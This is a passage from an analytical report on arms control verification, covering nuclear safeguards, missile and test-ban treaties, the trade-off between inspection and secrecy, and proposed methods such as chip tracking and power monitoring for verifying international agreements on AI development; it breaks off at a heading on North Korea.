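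Remeasuring everything at each visit would take too long. A full inventory of a large plant can occupy ten inspectors for one or two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down for it. Inspectors therefore leave cameras running and seal stored containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the last measurement still holds.

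If the figures do not match, the IAEA asks the government for an explanation and may measure again. If it cannot verify compliance, it can report the state to the United Nations without proof of a weapons programme. In practice, according to Baker, it seems to report only fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. There is no public evidence that any state has tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a plant under Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards.

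### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq built its nuclear weapons programme largely outside the facilities it had declared to the IAEA. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that the country had come close to making a nuclear weapon. Some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

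The diplomats who designed the safeguards around 1970 had not tried to cover secret plants. Baker collects experts' explanations for this, though the experts cite little evidence. They say the diplomats expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and thought most states lacked the skill to build them. They add that the diplomats believed governments would never let inspectors roam freely and that the IAEA had no good way to search. The agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but by custom it did so only if it already had credible evidence of a violation.

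After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers that it had neglected, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. The protocol made three main changes:

- States report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
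- Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice.
- Inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles, which a cloth can pick up from a surface.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verifying that a declaration is correct (everything on the list is as stated) and verifying that it is complete (nothing is missing). The older safeguards dealt mostly with correctness, and the protocol gave the IAEA some means to check completeness.

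Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies, better satellite images and records of suspicious purchases. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and tips led it to them in all but Iraq. The agencies need the IAEA too, because other governments may find it easier to dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies than a laboratory result from international inspectors.

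The protocol is also voluntary, and evaluations under it are slow. In 2021, 132 states had both the protocol and the older safeguards in force, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities.

### Missiles and nuclear tests

The first American and Soviet missile treaties, in the 1970s, relied on satellites alone because Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. Satellites can count silos, and the treaties forbade each side to hide its missiles from them. From the INF Treaty of 1987 onward, the two governments also exchanged lists of where every missile was and sent inspectors to check the lists. Mayhew and colleagues call this the lifecycle principle: both sides follow each missile from the factory until it is destroyed or converted.

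Most of the inspectors' work was simple. They counted missiles, measured them and compared serial numbers, at short notice and within a yearly quota of visits. A few problems needed more ingenuity, such as telling the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from the outside but carried one warhead instead of three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors did this by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

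The treaty also had to stop new SS-20s from leaving the factory. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked every vehicle large enough to carry one, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams watched the gates and the fence but did not enter the factories. Inspectors under these treaties went mostly to declared sites, so each government depended on its own intelligence to find secret ones.

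Nuclear test bans hardly need declarations, because an explosion produces signals that others can detect from far away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its network of about 300 sensor stations already operates. Some stations record waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and analysts calculate where the waves started from the times they reached different stations. Other stations collect radioactive particles, which distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Analysts can estimate where the particles came from by running a model of the winds backwards. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit a suspected site, provided that 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed.

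### How much a clean record proves

Baker compares three kinds of nuclear verification and finds that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failures, although weaker systems have had some.

| Type of treaty | Strongest system | Known or alleged violations | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared activities in Iran, which the IAEA detected | Safeguards alone missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
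| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits | Inspections and satellites under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | One banned Russian missile, which the United States detected | Satellites alone left several accusations unresolved |
| Test bans | The international sensor network | No clear case among states that signed the 1996 treaty | A possible secret test in 1979 remains in dispute |

Whether monitoring failed in the Russian case depends on what counts as a failure. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after work on the missile began. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate despite the delay, since the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

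A record this short is weak evidence of how often a system would miss a violation. Suppose states have tried to cheat three times and inspectors caught all three. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all three is (1 − *m*)^3, which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 0.63. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three successes are therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 percent. Inspectors would have to catch 29 out of 29 to bring that upper bound below 10 percent.

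Even this calculation is too generous, because it leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, since a government that builds the bomb for deterrence or prestige wants others to know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. But South Africa built six bombs and announced this only in 1993, after it had dismantled them.

The lack of attempts to cheat may be a success for inspections, if governments held back because they expected to be caught, or it may mean that they never wanted to cheat. The contrast between the older safeguards and the Additional Protocol is better evidence than the clean record, because several states exploited a specific weakness in the older safeguards and the protocol addressed it. However, how well the protocol works has hardly been tested.

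### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a right to inspect, and the Soviet Union exploited this to run a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no inspector could go and check. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

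Inspections might not have been enough. American and British experts visited four of the Soviet institutes in January 1991, already knowing from Pasechnik what to look for. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied everything, and the visit settled nothing officially. States later tried to negotiate a verification protocol for the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

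The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories and accept routine inspections. Inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. Finding undeclared weapons has been harder. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

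Any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but none demanded one in Syria. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. For AI, they suggest that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

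### What the treaty database shows

Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, where teams analysed a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, and these inspectors relied on cameras and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. If this pattern holds for AI, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably begin with the two governments' own inspectors, while one open to all states would need an agency. The agency might struggle to hire, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000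 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Few arms control agreements have strong verification, and governments have almost stopped making new ones that do. Wan, Tefera and colleagues find in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements have no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. These counts depend on a loose definition, since the paper's examples of independent inspection include the SALT agreements, which used only satellites.

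*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I got 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions, which the team attributes to politics. The superpowers had equal reasons and equal means to demand a lot from each other, so they could. The scores are based on what each treaty permits, using weights the team chose, so they don't measure how much cheating a system would catch.

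### Baker's case for checking chips

Baker's proposal for AI covers only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments would require those chips to have built-in verification features, such as a record of their activity that nobody can alter unnoticed. Inspectors would confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are and that nobody has tampered with them, then use the record to check compliance.

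Such a record could work roughly like a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, on which Baker relies. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's current weights. The developer keeps a full account of the training run. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust. If they arrive at the same weights, the account is probably true. A fingerprint that matches no declared run would reveal an undeclared run.

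Baker expects resistance to come mainly from fear of exposing secrets, cost, and the lack of laws and precedents. He argues that preparation could reduce each problem to a level that governments accepted in the nuclear case. Data centres may be sensitive, but so were nuclear missile bases, and the superpowers told each other where those were. He roughly estimates that interruptions for IAEA inspections cost about 0.002 percent of world output, and that chip inspections would cost about 0.006 percent even if AI chips produced everything in the world economy.

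To prepare, he says, engineers need to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owners' secrets or creating new security holes. Governments should also set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend when the political will appears. The IAEA grew this way. It first inspected only research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and after Iraq it began to look for undeclared ones.

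The call for a limited early system has good historical support. The argument about hardware is weaker, because the preparation Baker asks for includes solving the hardest part of the problem. He shows that the politics might be manageable if the engineers succeed, but gives less reason to expect that they will. He also acknowledges that nuclear inspectors never had to find violations in software, and that AI has no obvious counterpart to the uranium particles that centrifuges release. Some governments have accepted each of these burdens in one treaty or another, but governments might not accept all of them together for AI.

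### What is ready and what is not

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Methods for checking where chips are located are more mature than methods for checking what the chips are doing.

Counting chips is the most advanced part of AI verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could use each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are present, then check whether the site draws about as much electricity as those chips should need. Inspectors could also check a random sample, as they do with nuclear containers. Suppose a register lists the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, and someone has secretly removed 10,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see about 4,650 chips at random have a 90 percent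 chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, enough for the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, they would have to check about 2.7 million for the same chance. Sampling also cannot detect chips that were never registered.

Chips could also help to verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari considers software versions of this feasible in the near term, using a few dozen servers and costing less than $1 million over several years.

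Ansari sees no technical obstacle to inspectors visiting data centres today, but they could not see what the chips are calculating. Shavit's scheme and chips that count their own operations both still need research. Nvidia's H100 chip has security features that can verify some of its computations, but Ansari reports that they do not yet cover work spread across several chips, which includes every large training run.

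Other methods monitor the chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for this traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared sites or address whether the declared work was allowed.

Researchers have made faster progress with monitoring chips' electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained on recordings of permitted work raised an alarm when the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a very small model,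 and the method can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings used to train the program. At the test's false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips with separate probes would set off about 11,000 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting.

A single meter for the whole data centre would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from the regular rise and fall in their power use as they alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs that the operator did not try to hide. Against the most effective of eight ways of hiding a run, it still detected at least 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm a day across a thousand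 sites. In small experiments, training also needed roughly two to four times as much compute when it was hidden. The method has not been tested in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

No single method is reliable enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers: features on the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three layers each missed 40 percent of violations independently, together they would miss only 6.4 percent, but the figure would be higher if one trick could fool two of them. Governments could introduce the layers that rely on people fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group. Baker and his colleagues expect that cheats could get around the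 technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Which AI rules inspectors could check

The prospects depend heavily on what a treaty forbids.

| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of AI chips at a declared site | How many chips are there, and which ones | Feasible with access to the site |
| No undeclared clusters | That nobody has hidden chips elsewhere | Good for very large clusters, poor for small ones |
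| A limit on the size of training runs at declared sites | What the chips have been calculating | Promising experiments, but no proof at full scale |
| Safety tests before the wide release of a large model | That the results are genuine and the tested model is the one in use | Depends on the same unproven checks |
| No research into cheaper training methods | What researchers are working on | Only interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
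| Deletion of every copy of a dangerous model | That a file no longer exists anywhere | No reliable method |
| Human involvement in military decisions | How an officer reached a decision | No reliable method |

Compliance with a rule that models must be safe would be even harder to verify. Neutron detectors at Soviet missile bases made a physical measurement that experts could compare with an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors might one day confirm that a company ran a required test and reported the result accurately, but someone else would have to determine whether passing the test makes a model less dangerous.

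Baker and his colleagues also apply their six layers only to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Distilling a small model from a larger one can take 16 chips about a day. The methods now in development could therefore support a limit on building new frontier models much better than a limit on copying the abilities of existing ones.

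## The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that enough access to reassure one side may also reveal enough to endanger the other. An inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles, for example, also sees how to attack the base. This would help explain why rivals don't agree to inspections more often, even though arms races are expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two governments that foresee how an arms race will end could agree on the same outcome and save the money. Distrust alone doesn't explain why they don't, because an inspector with enough access makes trust unnecessary.

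### A model of arming and inspection

In their model, states A and B repeatedly divide something they both want. B can try to arm in secret. If it succeeds, everyone can see the new weapons, and B can demand a larger share. A can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which cause damage or use up resources. A deal avoids these losses. B does not arm, A offers B better terms, and the deal ends if A catches B cheating.

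Suppose first that there are no inspectors and A relies on its own satellites and spies. The deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here δ is the discount factor (the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period), λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding conflict, k is the cost of trying to arm, and G is what B gains from being newly armed. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

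With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.2 and G = 10, the right side is 0.75 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the deal needs a τ of about 0.33. If B could arm twice as quickly (λ = 0.2), the deal would need a τ of about 0.87.

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing of value except whether B was complying, some level of access would make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict. A cannot credibly promise to ignore that information, so B limits access.

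The same example can show how a deal becomes impossible. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 20, and a conflict would give A 12 and B 6, which leaves the surplus of 2. B would get 16 from a conflict once it was newly armed. Suppose also that A's unaided τ is 0.1, and that B loses whatever A gains in a conflict through inspections. With these numbers, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal with inspectors fails if inspections raise A's payoff from conflict by more than about 1.2.

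| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in conflict payoffs for each 0.1 added to τ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest τ that deters B from cheating | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Highest τ that is safe for B | 0.71 | 0.30 |

In the mild case, any level of access τ between 0.36 and 0.71 satisfies both sides. In the severe case, no level does, although both sides would be better off with a deal.

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors have to look closely and when they could see other secrets in the process. Plants that make nuclear bomb material are large and few, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's defences. Turning the material into a weapon could happen at almost any military base, so a ban on that step alone would require inspectors to visit the places governments most want to hide.

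### Iraq after 1991

Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, even after inspectors discovered its secret nuclear work in 1991, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence. By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone would have spared both countries a war.

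Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that proving that Iraq had disarmed would have put Saddam Hussein's life at risk. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how he was protected. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger on captured recordings, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

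This is strong evidence about why Iraq resisted inspection. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is less certain. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they entered the palaces and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the United States invaded four months later. Coe and Vaynman could answer that a few months of access under threat of invasion is very different from the permanent inspections a deal would have needed.

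### From the world wars to the Cold War

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors, but aircraft and armies were harder to monitor than battleships. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. The Allies had shown that inspection was possible by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919 closely enough to satisfy even the French.

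Britain would not accept arms inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that they might reveal that British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers also worried that inspections would show the French how little it could do to keep that promise. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

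Officials wrote these papers for their colleagues, which makes them better evidence of motives than public speeches. The papers show why Britain resisted, but not whether Germany would have kept to any limit once Hitler was in power.

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. The CIA concluded in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would expose more American secrets. For two decades, most of the arms limits the superpowers agreed on covered things that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of the 1972 SALT agreement, after the missile freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. Vaynman's later work with Volpe emphasises instead that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the model, either change raises the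 τ that a state can achieve without inspectors. The negotiators also adapted the limits to what satellites could detect by capping launchers rather than missiles.

The INF Treaty shows that better procedures can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, including at factories that made stealth aircraft and radar. They called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended against on-site inspections.

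The final INF Treaty kept resident inspectors outside the factory gates. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage, so inspectors at the Soviet plant told them apart by using an X-ray scanner to measure the second stage through the missile's container, without revealing the rest of the design. Moscow still complained later that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

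### Is domestic politics a better explanation?

Other scholars think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections carried no security risk, a government could adopt whatever level of inspection satisfied its hawks.

This reply assumes that hawks would accept a treaty with good enough inspections. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that opponents can keep raising the standard. For example, a country might muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents of a test ban could treat any remaining risk as disqualifying. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United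 States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation.

The appendix itself contains evidence for the political explanation. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Soviet politics also influenced the INF Treaty. In 1986 the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see the disorder in Soviet divisions, "all that shame". Gorbachev's political colleagues overruled the chief because they thought inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power.

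Domestic politics partly determines how severe a government thinks the trade-off is. This makes the theory harder to test, because any failed negotiation can be explained by saying that someone thought the risk was too high. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using documents written before the outcome was known. These show that the risk was often real, but not that it always decided the outcome.

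### What an inspector in a data centre could learn

Vaynman and Volpe return to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that inspections would risk exposing a country's algorithms, its training data and how it uses its models.

An AI data centre can hold at least four kinds of secrets:

- The weights. An inspector cannot walk out of a nuclear plant with a bomb's worth of plutonium unnoticed, but someone who copies the weights has the whole model.
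- The methods. Records of a training run may show how a company prepares its data, organises its chips and fixes failures. A rival could use them to build a better model of its own.
- The customers. Requests to a model can contain medical records, business plans or unpublished research.
- Military and intelligence work. The same chips may run it alongside commercial work. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta.

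Even very limited reports can reveal more as they accumulate. Daley notes that a series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. A government must also consider what future AI systems might infer from records that inspectors keep today. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also makes each record more useful for spying. The inspected state may then restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

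The risk differs between the two sides. The leading American laboratories keep their best weights secret, while Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish some of theirs. A Chinese inspector who copied American weights would therefore gain more than an American who copied weights that anyone can download. But China might have more to lose from exposing its military work, its chip supply or its unpublished models. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the side with more to lose sets the limit on access.

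### Checks that reveal only compliance

The most ambitious remedy is to let inspectors confirm that a rule was followed without seeing anything else. Daley calls this "filterability". The inspected party must also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* shows how this might work at the boundary of a data centre. The inspectors receive only fingerprints of the data entering or leaving, which do not reveal its contents. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner has misreported one record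 in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

The method has several problems. The sealed facility has to repeat the original calculations exactly, which is difficult with current AI systems. Someone has to guard both buildings against hidden transmitters. A cheat could still run forbidden work inside the data centre, because fingerprinting only makes it hard to get the results out unnoticed. The design also focuses on data centres that answer customers' requests, not on those that train models.

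Another approach uses cryptographic proofs that a computer performed a stated calculation. Full proofs are too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster kind, but these proofs may reveal some of the model's weights or internal values. It is also not known whether they are secure against a cheat who can forge the records without restriction.

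Some of the technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes cloud services that run a model in a protected part of the hardware, so that the owner of the machines can't see the weights and the model's developer can't see customers' requests. But users have to trust whoever designed and made the hardware. A company may trust an American supplier, but the Chinese government probably would not.

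### Joint equipment and limited access

Rivals could try to build equipment that both trust. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. An AI chip is much harder to check than equipment for measuring an explosion. The fingerprinting paper cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could alter a chip while designing, making or packaging it, and nobody could repair the fault afterwards. The fingerprinting design therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust.

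Experts can start developing such equipment before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. Daley thinks this is a useful precedent, but that the same pace would be far too slow for AI.

A simpler remedy is to limit where inspectors go. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit, arguing that Iran might have rejected a deal that gave the United States targets for a future attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. *Verifying International Agreements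 on AI* suggests that inspectors can also install cameras and check building plans for hidden rooms without looking at any software.

A government that wants to cheat will use the places inspectors cannot enter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government actively conceals a site, inspectors cannot rule out hidden capacity equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Even perfect secrecy at declared sites would not help inspectors find hidden ones. For that they would need access to warehouses, factories and perhaps military bases, much like the "anywhere, any time" inspections that both superpowers eventually rejected.

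An independent agency could carry out the inspections and report only whether it had found a violation. But both sides would have to trust the agency to report truthfully and to keep out spies, and Iraq had good reason to suspect that there were spies among the inspectors it admitted.

Limits on research raise the same problem more directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with such limits and ranks them partly by how much they intrude on privacy. But to confirm that a researcher is not developing a cheaper training method, an inspector may have to learn what the researcher is working on, which is often itself secret.

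To avoid inspecting AI models, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or technical markers. This might help with limits on weapons, but it would not help a government that fears losing control of a very capable civilian model. A state planning to cheat could also leave the markers off.

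### Commercial and military secrets

Commercial secrets should be easier to protect than military ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects military and intelligence work to be much harder to check than less sensitive civilian work, because very few methods reveal little enough to be acceptable there. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests a further reason. If an inspection costs a company $100 million in lost trade secrets, its government can compensate the company with money saved by avoiding an arms race. Compensation works less well for an exposed military weakness, because a rival that discovers the weakness can use it to take back any concessions it made.

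Companies may also gain from inspection. An article in Lawfare argues that customers are more likely to buy from an AI company if independent scrutiny shows that it obeys the law and protects their data. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators, but letting in people who might report to a rival government is a much bigger step.

Commercial secrecy can block an agreement on inspections, but companies sometimes accept inspectors if they have a say in the procedures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The American chemical industry, however, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to design inspections it could accept.

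For frontier AI, the difference between commercial and military secrets may be small. A company's weights and training methods are trade secrets, but a rival country's armed forces could use them too. If a government believes that leadership in AI will decide the military balance, it will guard a laboratory's methods as closely as its own military secrets. The distinction is more useful for older models and ordinary customer services, where a leak would cost money but do little for a foreign army. Governments could begin inspections with these systems, although they also have the least reason to limit them.

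## Timely detection and response

Inspectors who find a violation help only if somebody can still act on it. Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability, and detection time is how long the other parties take to notice. The response window is the difference:

response window = breakout time − detection time

If a breakout takes twelve months and detection takes three, the other parties have nine months to agree on a response, carry it out and let it work. If the breakout takes only two months, they discover it a month after it has succeeded. These times vary widely, from the hours that supervisors may have in a bank run to the years that a government needs to build a nuclear programme from nothing.

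### The IAEA's time goals

Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around breakout time. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, and estimates how long a state would need to turn that amount into metal bomb parts. The last column of the table below gives the agency's traditional inspection interval.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Interval |
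|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume a cheat who has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. They do not include the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

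According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, although the agency may accept longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. If the two are equal, almost no time is left to respond. The problem is worse for metal, because someone who steals it just after a monthly visit could finish bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The inspection schedule therefore works mainly by making a cheat expect early exposure. It gives other governments time to respond only where the cheat is less well prepared than the agency assumes.

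### Iran and the one-year breakout

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to guarantee that Iran would need longer to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. American officials estimated that Iran needed two to three months at the time, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year.

A bomb takes about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. At about 0.9 units a year each, they could do about 4,600 units a year, so Iran would have needed about 14 months to make enough for a bomb. It could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, and starting with that stock would have cut the time to about 12 months.

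The agreement also set deadlines for the response. Iran could delay inspectors at a suspicious site for at most 24 days, and the procedure for restoring UN sanctions took about 65. With a breakout time of one year, about nine months would have remained after both delays.

Nobody tested this window, because the agreement broke down publicly. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 1 percent of the total work, so by early 2023 American officials put the breakout time at about 12 days. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium by then, and inspectors lost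 track of it.

The calculation behind the one-year figure was sound. That much warning protected against a secret rush by Iran to build a bomb, but it couldn't keep a new American president from leaving the nuclear deal.

### North Korea and the missing response

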